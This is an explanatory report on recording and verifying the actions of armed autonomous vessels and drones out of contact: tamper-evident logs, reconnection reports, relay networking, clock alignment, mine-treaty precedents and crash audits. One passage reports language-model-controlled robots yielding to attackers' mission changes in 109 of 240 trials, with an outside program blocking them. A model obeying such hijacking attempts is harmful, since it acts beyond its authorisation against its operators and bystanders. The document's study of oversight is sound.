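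Suppose the patrol boat's operator fires its gun at 19:50, while the link is still working. The console saves what the operator saw, the commands, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander. The navy keeps this record. A "glass box", so called because its hardware and software are open to inspection, stores a fingerprint of the record and the time of the command. Gubrud and Altmann call the fingerprint and time together a "use of force identifier".

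The console then sends the identifier over the link to a second glass box on the boat, which has registered the shot, its time and a fingerprint of the boat's own data. The identifier's arrival shows that the boat and the console were in contact. The command's timestamp must also be earlier than the shot's, which requires accurate clocks. If an order takes a tenth of a second to arrive and the boat's clock is 0.45 seconds slow, even an unaltered record can show the gun firing before the operator gave the order.

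Inspectors from a treaty body would visit periodically to check the boxes and copy the identifiers. Altmann suggests they could also download the identifiers from a national server. They could later request the full record of an attack, chosen at random or because something looked suspicious. Altmann expects a delay of months, though probably not much more than a year, so that disclosing the record no longer affects the fighting. The government would then hand over the record, and the inspectors would calculate its fingerprint. If this matches the stored fingerprint, nobody has changed the record since that fingerprint was made.

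Inspectors could also gather evidence without relying on governments. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, suggests looking for reactions too fast for a human and for more drones than people could plausibly control, as signs of autonomy. Investigators could also examine the logs and hardware of downed drones. If a drone cannot receive commands, that is strong evidence that it acted alone. Kallenborn also treats the absence of an AI chip as strong evidence that a drone cannot act autonomously, but Mittelsteadt cautions that ordinary processors may be enough for small drones.

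Kallenborn accepts that encryption and self-destruct functions can obstruct this work. Losing the link also makes the hardware less informative, because a working receiver looks the same whether or not anyone was transmitting to it.

### An attack during the silence

Gubrud and Altmann designed their scheme to prove human control, and its best evidence is an identifier sent over a working link. If the gun had fired at 02:14, the boat's glass box would have registered a shot without a matching command. That could mean that the software chose a target, a fault fired the gun, or someone tampered with the box. A government would struggle to prove its innocence, and could blame a malfunction if it were guilty.

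The console could send an identifier with the target selection as well as after the shot. This small change would help when a person chose the target before the link failed. The loitering munition that lost contact at 20:10 would already carry evidence that an operator had selected the radar truck. Investigators would still need the munition's tracking record to establish whether it struck that truck.

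If nobody selected the target, the commander's advance authorisation is the only human decision the record can show. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a signed authorisation for robots that a language model controls. The authorisation names the robot and sets the permitted actions, objects, area and time. A separate program blocks anything else. In 109 of 240 trials, the models went along with an attacker's attempt to change the mission, and the program blocked all 109 unauthorised actions. The patrol boat could carry an advance control directive in this form, and each log entry could cite it.

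A signed directive would show who authorized the boat to act and within what limits. It is most useful for prohibitions. An order to keep the gun locked, together with a complete log and a full magazine, would be convincing evidence that the boat did not fire. But Chepuri and Srivastava warn that a signature does not prove a mission is safe or correctly written, and cannot prevent misuse if the permission is too broad.

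If a commander signs an authorisation to attack any armoured vehicle in a rectangular area, the signature proves that a person approved the search but not that a person chose the vehicle attacked. Gubrud and Altmann want a human to select each target, so such an attack would violate their proposed treaty however well the government documented it. A government could also lodge many different authorisations before launch and later produce the one that fits what happened. Inspectors should therefore accept only one authorisation per machine and mission, with any replacement lodged before the communication link fails.

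### Secrecy, missing records and staged evidence

The obvious military objection is that the records could expose secrets. Altmann replies that the records stay in national hands, that nobody can reconstruct them from their fingerprints, and that inspectors would request them only after the delay. Gubrud and Altmann add that a stolen database of identifiers would contain only "strings of gibberish". This is slightly overstated. Each identifier includes a time, so an enemy with the list could learn when and how often a force had attacked.

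Handing over a record is harder because inspectors need the complete record to check a single fingerprint, so the government cannot black out a sensitive camera image. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) describes a system that avoids this problem by sealing each field separately and combining the fingerprints. Each country sends the other sealed updates about its warheads and later opens only the fields that the other requests, such as a location.

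The system adds a secret random value to each field before calculating its fingerprint. Without that value, if a field's only options were "locked" and "unlocked", the other side could calculate both fingerprints and see which one matched. The system also combines an American and a Russian hash function, because neither country trusts the other's. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies demonstrated a prototype to the US State Department in 2023.

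Under Altmann's plan, the inspectors choose which attacks to examine, which makes it harder for a government to disclose only what makes it look innocent. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, suggests a possible quota of random checks. If 5 of 100 recorded attacks were illegal and inspectors examined 20 at random, they would have a 68 percent chance of selecting at least one illegal one. But they cannot select an attack that left no identifier, for example because the government used an unregistered weapon. Altmann acknowledges that researchers still need to study cheating systematically.

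Forged inputs are the most serious weakness. A government could let software choose the targets while a person presses a button each time, and the fingerprint would still match. Gubrud and Altmann admit it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command, and they aim only for evidence that is hard to forge. Their immediate time stamp does prevent a government from staging the video afterwards.

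The warhead system also depends on truthful data, but Perry and Zhukov argue that the United States and Russia have strong reasons to keep accurate warhead records, since errors could lead to a lost or stolen weapon. A navy has less reason to keep an accurate record of its own mistake. Mittelsteadt argues that imperfect checks are still worthwhile because they make cheating riskier and more expensive. This is a good argument for monitoring thousands of attacks, but it does little to help a skipper with a single complaint.

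There is also no treaty body to run the scheme. Altmann considers political will the main obstacle, and Uppsala University (2026) argues that arms verification depends on a mutual trust that has disappeared. Altmann suggests that governments could start without a treaty by having a trusted intermediary hold the fingerprints. A navy that expects complaints from fishing crews could do this on its own.

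### Erasing the data or keeping them

An enemy who captures the patrol boat could learn from its log where it patrols, what its radar detects and that its software mistakes trawlers for buoys. The boat's commander would understandably want to erase the log first. The Global Hawk reportedly erased its data before it crashed in 1999. But erasing the log also destroys the evidence about the trawler, so an officer might do it to hide what happened.

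Encryption removes much of this conflict. Since the recorder has already destroyed the keys to its earlier entries, the software needs to erase only the current key. The enemy then cannot read the log, but the navy can if it gets the boat back. A neutral inquiry could also obtain the log from the captors and, with the navy's help, decrypt it and check its seals. The software should also erase any unencrypted pictures and its recognition model. The manufacturer has another copy of the model, but the boat may hold the only copy of the log.

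Encryption does nothing for a log at the bottom of the sea, so the boat needs other protection as well.

| Method | If someone alters the log | If an enemy captures the boat | If the boat sinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption with changing keys | Exposes changes, unless the forger has the starting key | Earlier entries stay secret | No help |
| Protected memory | Stops other software from rewriting entries | Slows the enemy down | Helps only if someone recovers it |
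| Ejected recorder | No help without seals | May escape, or the enemy may find it | Can float free, but misses later events |
| Copies on other vehicles | A forger must change every copy | The other copies survive, but the enemy may capture them too | The other copies survive |

*Autonomous Strike UAVs for Counterterrorism Missions* (2024) proposes a tamper-proof black box that allows new entries but no changes to old ones. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) recommends that high-impact cyber defence software send its records to such a store through a one-way channel, so that the software cannot change them later. Records are harder to protect when an enemy captures the hardware. *Runtime Verification for Trustworthy Computing* (2023) assumes that an attacker who has the hardware cannot extract the keys from a security chip. That may be reasonable if the attacker has only an hour aboard a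 boat, but an enemy with a laboratory could work on the chip for months.

An ejected recorder needs a beacon so that the navy can find it, but the enemy can follow the beacon too. Without a beacon, the recorder could drift for miles before anyone looks for it.

Other vehicles can hold either the log or just its fingerprints. Schneier and Kelsey suggest that machines exchange fingerprints and enter them in one another's logs, so that a forger would have to alter several logs consistently. One 32-byte fingerprint a minute is only 19 kilobytes in ten hours, which even a slow underwater sound link could carry. But a fingerprint can only confirm a log that still exists, so another boat needs the entries themselves to replace a lost one. The parameters and object list alone require about 224 kilobits a second, which a short-range radio can carry if the commander has not ordered radio silence.

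### Munitions that destroy their own record

A loitering munition normally destroys its log when it hits its target, so it must transmit the record before impact, or another platform must hold it. Altmann proposes that such weapons send their data to the control station before the attack, so that the station can calculate and store both fingerprints, but admits that the detailed rules do not exist yet. This plan fails if no data from the munition reaches the station.

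The munition should try to transmit even if it has received nothing for several minutes, because its downlink may still work. A one-kilobyte summary and a 50-kilobyte picture take about four seconds to send at 100 kilobits a second, during which a munition flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 113 metres. It must therefore start sending at least that far from the target, and the record it sends will not cover the last few seconds. Under radio silence it must not send anything.

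A nearby reconnaissance drone could receive a munition's data over a short-range link and film the impact. If several munitions attack in turn, each can hold the record of the one before, but the last one needs some other platform to hold its record. A munition could also drop a small encrypted memory unit before its final dive, though someone would have to find it, probably in enemy territory.

Suppose the munition sent against the radar truck loses contact at 20:10 and explodes at 20:14, with no other platform in range. The operator's selection, the last picture and the signed orders survive, and investigators may recover some wreckage, but none of this is likely to show whether the munition was still tracking the truck at 20:13. An unfinished log proves nothing either, because every munition that explodes as intended leaves one. If civilians may be near the target, the commander should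 arrange for another platform to watch the attack, or have the munition set to disarm itself if it loses contact.

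## Handing over the record on reconnection

A munition usually destroys its log when it explodes, but the patrol boat still has its whole record aboard when the link returns at 06:00. The link is too slow to send everything at once. *Autonomous Vehicles in Support of Naval Operations* (National Research Council, 2005) gave a rate of a "few hundred" kilobits a second for drones' command data. If the boat's link carries 256 kilobits a second, a night's video from one camera would take almost a week to send, so the commander has to decide before launch what the boat sends first.

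The boat and the shore station first prove their identities to each other, and the gun stays locked while they do. The boat then sends a short summary, called the reconnection report, ahead of the full log. The shore station stores the report, calculates its fingerprint and sends the fingerprint back as an acknowledgement. If no acknowledgement arrives within a few seconds, the boat sends the report again before anything else. Next, the boat sends priority extracts, such as the minutes when the gun moved or something came close. It sends the rest of the log by radio if there is time; otherwise, a technician collects it after the boat is recovered.

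The order of sending matters because the link may fail again. In one minute, the link can carry 1.92 megabytes, enough for the report and about a minute of detailed records. If the boat sent video first, the shore would receive only four seconds of footage in that minute, showing dark sea.

### A specimen report

| Field | Specimen entry |
|---|---|
| Orders and software | Number of the signed directive. Steering 4.2, recognition model 17, settings file 9 |
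| Position | Inside the patrol area, to within 20 m. Heading for the recovery point, 48 nautical miles away, at 8 knots |
| Health | Fuel for 8 hours. Port camera failed at 01:52 |
| Time out of contact | 20:00 to 06:00, in both directions |
| Permissions used | Patrolled and watched until 05:00, then left to keep the fuel reserve. Gun locked since 20:00:10 |
| Use of force | None. Magazine full |
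| Departures from plan | None detected |
| Gaps in the log | None in 360,000 entries. No port camera pictures after 01:52 |
| Clock | Onboard quartz, error up to 0.72 s |
| Fingerprint | Latest fingerprint in the hash chain |

The operator learns from the report that an armed boat is heading for the coast because it is short of fuel and following its orders. If the boat had fired, the report should also include the time and place, the rounds fired, the target and who selected it, with a picture if one exists.

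A fixed form is better than free text because an empty field is easier to notice than a missing sentence. The text above needs about 2 kilobytes. A position for every minute of the night, at 16 bytes each, adds 9.6 kilobytes. In a 20-kilobyte report, that leaves room for about 200 entries from the list of objects the boat detected.

The person who reads the report may not be the one who launched the boat. In 2025 a US Navy drone boat called Lightfish crossed the Atlantic in just over two months, and control of it passed between the Navy's numbered fleets at least twice a day (Hagen, 2025, *Success at Sea*). An officer who took over at midnight may never have seen the patrol boat's orders, so the report has to identify them, and the shore station should display them beside the report.

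### What the boat's own summary leaves out

The entry "None detected" under departures from plan is wrong. The boat came too close to the trawler at 02:14, but its software had classified the trawler as a buoy and so detected no breach. A summary that relies on the software's assessments will repeat any mistakes in them.

Reporting measurements alongside the judgements would fix this. The spare space should hold the closest radar echoes of the night, whatever the software classified them as. An officer would then see "object 31, buoy, 150 metres, 02:14" and could check the chart. If the chart shows no buoy there, the officer has found the problem before the skipper complains.

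For the same reason, the boat's software should not decide which extracts are important. The commander can choose the first ones in advance, using the triggers that make the recorder save pictures, such as any movement of the gun. After that, people ashore should choose, but they want different things. The operator needs to know whether the boat can get home, while an investigator wants the minutes around 02:14. An operator who may be to blame also has a reason not to ask for the relevant minutes, so a second person, outside the operator's unit, should be able to request extracts.

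That second person could also ask for ten random minutes of the log, which the boat could send in about nine minutes without video. This would help check that the log is readable and complete, but it is a poor way to find a single incident, because ten random minutes out of 600 would include 02:14 only about once in 60 nights.

### How long the log takes to send

The transfer time in seconds is the size in bytes times 8, divided by 256,000.

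| What the boat sends | Size | Time at 256 kbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnection report | 20 kB | 0.6 seconds |
| One minute of parameters and candidate objects | 1.7 MB | 53 seconds |
| Two minutes of video, one camera | 60 MB | 31 minutes |
| Parameters for the whole night | 0.29 GB | 2.5 hours |
| Candidate objects for the whole night | 0.72 GB | 6.25 hours |
| Video for the whole night, one camera | 18 GB | 6.5 days |

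These times assume that the boat has the link to itself and sends no new data, but it keeps recording after 06:00. Sending new parameters as they are recorded takes up 64 kilobits a second, which lengthens the 2.5-hour transfer to 3 hours 20 minutes. If the boat also sends new candidate objects, only 32 kilobits a second remain for the backlog, and clearing the night's parameters and objects takes almost three days. Sending live video to an operator would slow the transfer further.

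The boat should reach its recovery point at about noon. By then it can have sent the report, a few extracts and the night's parameters. The rest can stay in the boat's memory until it arrives. Delivering 18 gigabytes this way in six hours is equivalent to sending 6.7 megabits a second, 26 times the speed of the link. The technician should copy the memory without writing to it and check the copy against the fingerprint from 06:00.

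### Passing the log through other machines

The boat might not have to wait for its own link to shore. A reconnaissance drone that flies past at 04:00 could take a copy of the record over a short-range radio and deliver it when the drone next has contact with the shore. This is store-and-forward networking, in which each machine keeps data until it can reach the next one. The most developed standard for it is the Bundle Protocol, originally meant for spacecraft, which packs data into units called bundles.

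The protocol now has a good record in space. NASA's *Delay / Disruption Tolerant Networking* reports that the PACE ocean-observing satellite has sent more than 34 million bundles without losing any. This is better evidence than the older criticism in *Assessing and improving an approach to delay-tolerant networking* (Wood, 2012), which tested an earlier version in space and on the ground and found weaknesses in its architecture. However, PACE does not face jamming or attack, as military machines may.

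The current specification, by Burleigh, Fall and Birrane, in *Bundle Protocol Version 7*, does not ensure that a bundle arrives. It leaves that to extensions and to the software at each end. Several of its rules could catch out a navy that used it for logs:

- Every bundle has a lifetime, and a machine must delete it when that runs out. If an engineer set the lifetime at six hours, bundles from 20:00 would be gone by 02:00, with nobody ashore having seen them.
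- Status reports are off by default, because they can flood a network. With one relay between boat and shore, a single bundle can produce five of them.
- A "delivered" report means only that the data reached the receiving program. The program may still have crashed before it saved them.

A large file need not wait for a long contact, because the protocol lets a machine split a bundle and send the pieces separately.

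To make delivery more dependable, engineers are restoring a feature called custody transfer, which the current version moved out of the core protocol. *Custody Transfer and Compressed Status Reporting for Bundle Protocol Version 7* (Le Bihan, Flentge and Fraire, 2025) describes how it works. The sender numbers its bundles and keeps a copy of each. The next machine checks whether it has enough storage and a route onwards, then accepts or refuses custody. The sender may delete its copy only after the next machine accepts. One short message can report on a range of bundles. If it shows that 1 to 40 and 42 to 60 have arrived, the sender needs to resend 41. *BPv7 Custody Transfer and Compressed Status Reporting* (Flentge and Jeck, November 2025) described the experimental specification as almost ready.

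The number of confirmations the sender should wait for depends on the value of the data. *Reliability Considerations for Delay-Tolerant Networks*, a working draft by Birrane, Pellegrini and White (2026), sets out classes of service that require no confirmations, one, or at least two. If a machine deletes data as soon as it has sent them, a loss on the way is permanent. If each relay drone has a 5 percent chance of being shot down before it delivers the log, sending copies on two drones reduces the chance of losing the log to 0.25 percent, provided the risks to the two drones are independent.

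The patrol boat has room to keep its log, so even after a relay accepts a copy, it should delete nothing until the shore station has saved the file, returned a matching fingerprint and made a second copy. If an acknowledgement gets lost, the boat sends the same entries twice, which does no harm because they are numbered. A forged acknowledgement is more dangerous, since it could make the boat erase its only copy. The boat must therefore authenticate acknowledgements as strictly as orders. The Bundle Protocol does not guarantee this, because its security features are optional for any given bundle.

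The word "custody" can also mislead. In an email reproduced in CCSDS's *Bundle custody transfer and reliable CLs* (2022), Scott Burleigh, who helped write the protocol, warned that network nodes "have no will" and cannot take responsibility. A relay's acceptance of custody means only that its software should behave in a certain way. The navy still needs a named person to be responsible for the log until it is safely ashore.

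### Clocks that disagree

Once several logs are ashore, investigators have to put their entries in order, but the machines' clocks will differ. A quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million drifts by up to 0.72 seconds in ten hours (36,000 seconds × 0.00002). Two such clocks may drift in opposite directions and end up 1.44 seconds apart.

Suppose two patrol boats, A and B, almost collide at 03:10 because they turn towards each other. They had exchanged two messages shortly before.

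| Event | Boat A's log | Boat B's log |
|---|---|---|
| B sends its position to A | Received 03:09:49.4 | Sent 03:09:50.0 |
| A sends its position to B | Sent 03:10:00.0 | Received 03:10:00.8 |
| A starts to turn | 03:10:19.5 | |
| B starts to turn | | 03:10:20.0 |

The recorded times put A's turn half a second before B's. But B's message appears to have reached A 0.6 seconds before B sent it. A message can't arrive before it is sent, so B's clock must have been at least 0.6 seconds ahead of A's. The same rule applied to A's message to B shows that B's clock was at most 0.8 seconds ahead. On A's clock, B therefore turned between 03:10:19.2 and 03:10:19.4, which is 0.1 to 0.3 seconds before A.

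Without those messages, the clocks could have differed by about a second in either direction, and investigators could not have said which boat turned first. Unless they are under radio silence, boats that work together should therefore exchange short numbered messages every minute or so and log each one sent and received.

The shore station can also compare each boat's clock with its own at 06:00. If a boat's clock is 0.40 seconds slow and drifted steadily, it was about 0.25 seconds slow at 02:14. This is an estimate, because a quartz crystal's rate changes slightly with temperature. The software should record the correction as a new entry, since changing the old times would break the hash chain.

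An inaccurate clock can also cause records to be deleted in transit. Burleigh and colleagues let machines without accurate clocks number their bundles with a counter that never resets, and measure each bundle's age separately. But they warn that a machine may behave unexpectedly if it does not detect that its clock is inaccurate. If an enemy's false satellite signal moved a relay's clock forward by two days, the relay could treat a log with a one-day lifetime as expired and delete it.

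Logs can conflict about what the boats detected and where they were, as well as about time. Boat A may have recorded a buoy where boat B recorded a trawler, or a false navigation signal may have shifted one boat's track by 3 kilometres. Investigators should keep both original logs and explain the difference instead of merging them into one account. Matching logs are not always strong evidence, because if both boats use recognition model 17, both may have made the same mistake.

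### Reporting late by design

Underwater vehicles have long handed over their records on reconnection. Ocean gliders, which sink and rise by changing their buoyancy, have no radio contact during a dive. Teledyne Marine says its Redwing glider surfaces every 8 to 12 hours to fix its position and exchange data and instructions by satellite. At its average speed of 0.75 knots, it can travel 9 nautical miles in 12 hours, not counting the effect of currents.

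A glider's surfacing message is a simple reconnection report. One in a May 2025 log gives the vehicle's name, the reason it surfaced, the mission and the time (Rutgers, 2025). After sending its data, the glider waited for an operator to tell it to resume. The university's shore server also handles files in a sensible order. It sent a file of instructions to another glider, archived a copy and only then deleted the file from its outgoing queue (Rutgers, 2022).

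Vehicles can carry other machines' records too. ECO Magazine described gliders acting as "data trucks" that collected readings from instruments moored in the deep ocean and delivered them in batches when they surfaced. The method suits moderate amounts of data that can arrive late. A navy could use it to collect the logs of vehicles that have to stay submerged.

Waiting at the surface is fine for a research glider but risky for a military vehicle, which gives away its position by transmitting. A 0.6-second report gives an enemy far less opportunity to locate the vehicle than sending parameters for 2.5 hours. Near an enemy, the vehicle should send the report, move away or dive, and send the rest of the log later. It could also pass the log to a nearby relay at low power, which is harder to detect at a distance.

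Under radio silence, the boat can't complete the identity check described earlier, because the check requires it to transmit a random number. It can still listen, and it could accept signed, numbered orders with an expiry time if they only call it home or narrow its permissions. Its report has to wait until it can transmit again. The commander should probably let the boat break silence if it has used force, because people nearby may need rescuing.

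### What the law already requires for mines and unexploded weapons

No treaty requires a navy to hand over a patrol boat's log, but states have agreed to record other weapons they leave unattended. The strictest recording rules are in UNMAS's *Amended Protocol II* (1996), the mine protocol whose self-destruction rates could be a model for fallbacks. It has 107 parties, according to the United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines*.

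A force that lays mines by hand must record the minefield's position relative to at least two reference points, along with the number and type of mines, their fuses, their lifetime and when it laid them. For mines that aircraft or artillery scatter, it must record the estimated area, usually by its corners, and the time until they destroy themselves. The protocol forbids scattering mines without such a record. The force must hold copies at a level of command high enough to keep them as safe as possible, so the record does not depend on the unit that laid the mines.

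When active fighting ends, each side must use its records to protect civilians. It must also give the other side and the UN Secretary-General the records of mines in areas it no longer controls. But while one side's forces are still in the other's territory, either side may withhold the information for security reasons, and must release it once those reasons lapse.

Protocol V of 2003 extends the idea to other explosive weapons that fail to explode or that a force abandons, but its requirements are much weaker. Under the text in FCDO's *Protocol on Explosive Remnants of War* (2023), a British government edition, states must record and keep information "to the maximum extent possible and as far as practicable", and share it after the fighting, subject to their legitimate security interests. A voluntary technical annex recommends recording the areas attacked, the type and approximate number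 of weapons, and the likely location of unexploded ones. Britain had not ratified the protocol when it published this edition.

Protocol V is relevant to a loitering munition that comes down without exploding. Its owner may have lost contact with it by then and be unable to record its final position. If a disposal area was chosen before launch, the owner can at least record where the munition should have landed, along with how to recognise it and make it safe. If the munition chooses its own landing place while out of contact, the owner can report only a large circle in which it may have landed.

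Neither protocol would cover a weapon lost in the open sea. The mine protocol excludes anti-ship mines, and Protocol V applies only on land and in internal waters. The nearest precedent at sea is the Hague Convention of 1907. Under the text published by the U.S. State Department, a country must notify its former enemy at the end of a war of the positions of anchored mines it laid off that enemy's coast. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, an article on the treaty's history, notes that the treaty has never strictly applied in any war since 1907 but concludes that it has influenced customary law.

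These duties are a useful but limited precedent for machines out of contact. An anchored or buried mine normally stays where someone put it, so a record made when it was laid remains useful for years. A patrol boat moves and makes decisions, so most of its record can't exist until it has acted. The treaties also cover where weapons are and how to make them safe, but not why a weapon attacked something. They do require some warnings during the fighting. Under the mine protocol, for example, a force must give advance warning of mines that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit, and must tell UN peacekeepers who ask where the known minefields in their area are. But it can keep its full records from the enemy until the fighting ends. Such rules can help a farmer returning to mined land, but a trawler skipper complaining about an incident the night before would need information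 much sooner.

The ban on scattering mines without a record would also work well for armed machines that operate out of contact. A navy could refuse to launch one unless its recorder works, its orders are on file ashore and there is a plan for getting its log back.

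## Auditing what the machine did

At about noon the patrol boat reaches its recovery point and a technician copies its memory. The navy can then audit the boat's actions overnight by establishing what it did, whether its orders allowed it, and why it happened. The auditor should be someone who did not sign the orders, operate the boat or build it. The table applies the steps to the trawler skipper's complaint, with invented results.

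| Step | What the auditor does | Result for the trawler complaint |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Secure the log | Freezes every copy, lists everyone who handles them and works only on duplicates | Holds the boat's memory, the shore station's log, the signed directive and the 06:00 report |
| 2. Check its integrity | Recalculates the fingerprints and counts the entries | All 360,000 entries present and unaltered |
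| 3. Rebuild the timeline | Puts every source on one clock and marks where each entry came from | Boat within 500 m of the trawler from 02:12:10 to 02:16:02 |
| 4. Compare with the authorisation | Goes through every limit in the directive | Distance limit broken. Area, time and gun limits kept |
| 5. Replay the decision | Reruns the same software on the same inputs, then changes one input at a time | "Buoy" again. With the object relabelled as a trawler, the boat turns away |
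| 6. Seek outside evidence | Collects charts, coastal radar, witnesses and other vessels' records | No buoy on the chart. The trawler's own plotter confirms its position |
| 7. Assign the cause | Tests design, orders, operation and enemy action separately | The recognition model, and a distance rule that exempted buoys |

The timeline can correct first impressions, such as the skipper's mistaken belief that the gun was aimed at the trawler. The gun pointed forward and the boat approached bow first, but the boat never headed straight for the drifting trawler. When the boat was 500 metres away, the barrel pointed about 17 degrees to one side of the trawler, and at the closest point it pointed 90 degrees away. A crew on deck at night could easily have believed that the gun was aimed at them.

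To assign the cause, the auditor takes each possible fault in turn and asks whether the boat would still have come too close without it. The auditor can rule out a false navigation signal, because a radar fix agreed with the satellite position. If a replay with a simulated port-camera view still gives "buoy", the failed camera probably made no difference. That leaves the model's error, which is a design fault, and the exemption for buoys. The exemption is a fault in the orders if the commander knew about it and signed anyway, or another design fault if nobody told the commander.

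American accident boards state their findings by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that each is more likely true than not. That is a modest standard, especially when a conclusion depends on several findings. If three independent findings are each 80 percent likely, the chance that all three are true is 51 percent. An auditor should therefore state how confident they are in each step, and should be allowed to answer "cannot tell".

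### Two Global Hawks

In August 2011, the pilot of an EQ-4B, a Global Hawk that relayed communications, lost all links with the aircraft at 51,000 feet over Afghanistan. It began to fall 25 seconds later, and the dive tore off both wings, according to *Single Part Breaking Lost a $72 Million Drone* (2012). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Questions Remain over Cause of Global Hawk Crash* reports that after the links failed, radar tracked the aircraft as it flew on, until ordinary turbulence made it lose control.

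The investigators could not determine a clear cause, but found that a partly separated connector had substantially contributed by cutting power to the motors that move the ailerons and spoilers, the surfaces that roll the aircraft. *Single Part Breaking Lost a $72 Million Drone* treats this as the explanation and adds that loose screws had probably let the part shake free. The two accounts also give different dates for the crash, 11 and 20 August. Nobody recovered the avionics, and American bombers later struck the wreckage. For those 25 seconds, the board probably had little evidence except radar, which can track an aircraft's path but cannot measure the voltage at its motors.

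A month earlier, an armed Predator drone had lost its downlink on a mission in Afghanistan. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation* lists it as lost and presumed crashed, with a Hellfire missile aboard. If villagers had later reported an explosion, investigators would have struggled to show whether the drone had fired its missile, because they did not have the aircraft.

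The 2017 investigation had far more evidence. On 21 June, an RQ-4B, a reconnaissance version of the Global Hawk, broke up near Lone Pine, California, 49 minutes after take-off. It carried four navigators, devices that each measure the aircraft's position and tilt. The pilot had disabled two soon after take-off, as the procedure required. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* reconstructs what followed.

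| Time after the first error | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The navigator in charge falsely reports that the left wing is dropping |
| 3 s | The aircraft rolls right to correct the false reading |
| 5.5 s | It has rolled about 152 degrees and is nearly upside down |
| 17 s | It regains control of its roll but keeps gaining speed |
| 23.5 s | It reaches the highest airspeed its instruments can show |
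| 33.9 s | It probably breaks up |
| 35 s | The onboard recording ends |

The most useful evidence was a recording from all four navigators. The two disabled ones were still working normally, so the investigators could see that the navigator in charge deviated from the other three. With data from that navigator alone, they would have seen what looked like a sensible correction to a dropping wing. A recorder should therefore keep readings from sensors the software is not using, including those an operator has switched out of the control loop.

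The investigators got the pilot's commands from the control stations' logs. To align the clocks, they found one command that both the aircraft and a control station had recorded. One match corrects a constant difference between two clocks but not drift. On a 49-minute flight, a drift of 20 parts per million adds up to only 0.06 seconds, but the records of the patrol boat's ten-hour night need a match at each end. Both control stations lost contact during the dive and then received only one more packet of data. Without the onboard recording, the investigators would have had no detailed data on the last seconds.

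Still, the board never learned why the navigator failed, despite tests on the recovered unit and others like it. Northrop Grumman, which built the aircraft and whose contractors were flying it that day, received the suspect parts for testing. Few other organisations have the equipment, but an independent engineer should at least watch such tests. The serial number on one recovered navigator also did not match the maintenance records. The board found no sign that this contributed to the crash, but a similar error in the recorded software version would make a replay worthless.

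A military can protect a drone's secrets and still preserve evidence of what went wrong. After an MQ-9A Reaper made a forced landing in August 2025, the U.S. Air Force recovered its sensitive equipment before demolishing the rest. Investigators traced the loss to a chafed wire that had starved the engine of fuel. This case is easier than the one in 2011 because the crew still controlled the aircraft when it came down.

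### What the crew of the Vincennes remembered

When a log is missing, the memories of people who were watching may be a poor substitute. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner with about 290 people aboard. The crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter descending to attack.

The inquiry, published as the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), handled the ship's data tapes well. A courier took them to a naval laboratory in Virginia, where staff signed for them, copied them and analysed the data. The tapes showed that the aircraft had climbed steadily to 13,500 feet while transmitting a civilian identification code. One operator remembered it descending through 7,800 feet at 445 knots shortly before the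 launch. Another said of the 7,800-foot figure, "I haven't been able to get out of my mind." At the moment the first operator described, the tapes showed the aircraft at about 12,000 feet, climbing, at 380 knots.

Three other crew members supported the operator who had reported the descent, but it is unclear whether they had reached that view independently. They shared voice circuits, so one person's mistake could have shaped what the others remembered. The mistake also reached the public when Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first announced that the aircraft had been descending at 7,500 feet, according to Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*. An auditor should take statements before witnesses see the log or compare memories, and a government should wait for the data before announcing what happened.

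Memory was more useful where the tapes had gaps. Several of the crew remembered a military identification code that the main system never recorded. The general who reviewed the inquiry accepted that the ship had received such a code once, on a separate indicator, perhaps from a military aircraft on the ground. The tapes covered the airliner's flight in detail, but the investigators could not extract data from the displays used by the captain, who decided to fire, and two of his senior officers. They therefore could not tell what those three had done at their consoles. The equivalent on the patrol boat would be a log that records the radar picture but not the operator's screen.

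Even good data allowed two explanations of the false descent. The inquiry attributed it to stress and to "scenario fulfillment", in which people fit what they perceive to what they expect. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* describes a mix-up over track numbers. The airliner's track number had changed from 4474 to 4131. The captain asked about 4474 and was told that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of another aircraft that had since been given that number. The tapes support this account. They show one operator calling up track 4474 for five seconds, when it was 110 nautical miles away and moving at 448 knots. That aircraft was then at 11,900 feet, so the mix-up explains the remembered speed better than the remembered height. The inquiry's explanation suggests a need for better training, and the mix-up suggests that the computer should not reuse track numbers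 so quickly.

### Blaming the crew or the design

A crash in Japan raises the same choice for a lost-link fallback. On 22 August 2023 an MQ-9A touched down at Kanoya, and three seconds later the control station lost its uplink. The fallback opened the throttle, as designed, and within nine seconds the aircraft was airborne again. Six seconds later the link returned and control passed automatically to the pilot, whose throttle lever was still at idle from the landing. The aircraft stalled and hit the runway 15 seconds after the link came back.

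The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, from an inquiry that ended in May 2025, attributes the accident to the loss of the uplink and the crew's failure to follow the go-around procedure. That procedure required them to match the throttle to the fallback's setting or switch off the ground antenna. The board describes the automatic handover in detail but does not list it as a cause or contributing factor.

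That is too narrow, because the aircraft would probably not have stalled if it had kept flying itself until the lever matched the engine setting. The crew deserve some of the criticism, since they had an audible alarm, a red warning and a briefing on this emergency, and had experienced link problems daily. But they had only 15 seconds between losing the link and regaining it, and a safe design should not depend on two people reacting correctly in that time.

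The inquiry into another Global Hawk crash, in North Dakota in August 2021, divided the blame similarly. A pilot's workstation had frozen, and the aircraft flew home on a preprogrammed route. Air Combat Command's *RQ-4B Accident Investigation Report Released* gives the cause as errors by a second pilot and an instructor. It lists two contributing factors, the frozen workstation and the lack of a written procedure about sending too many status requests at once.

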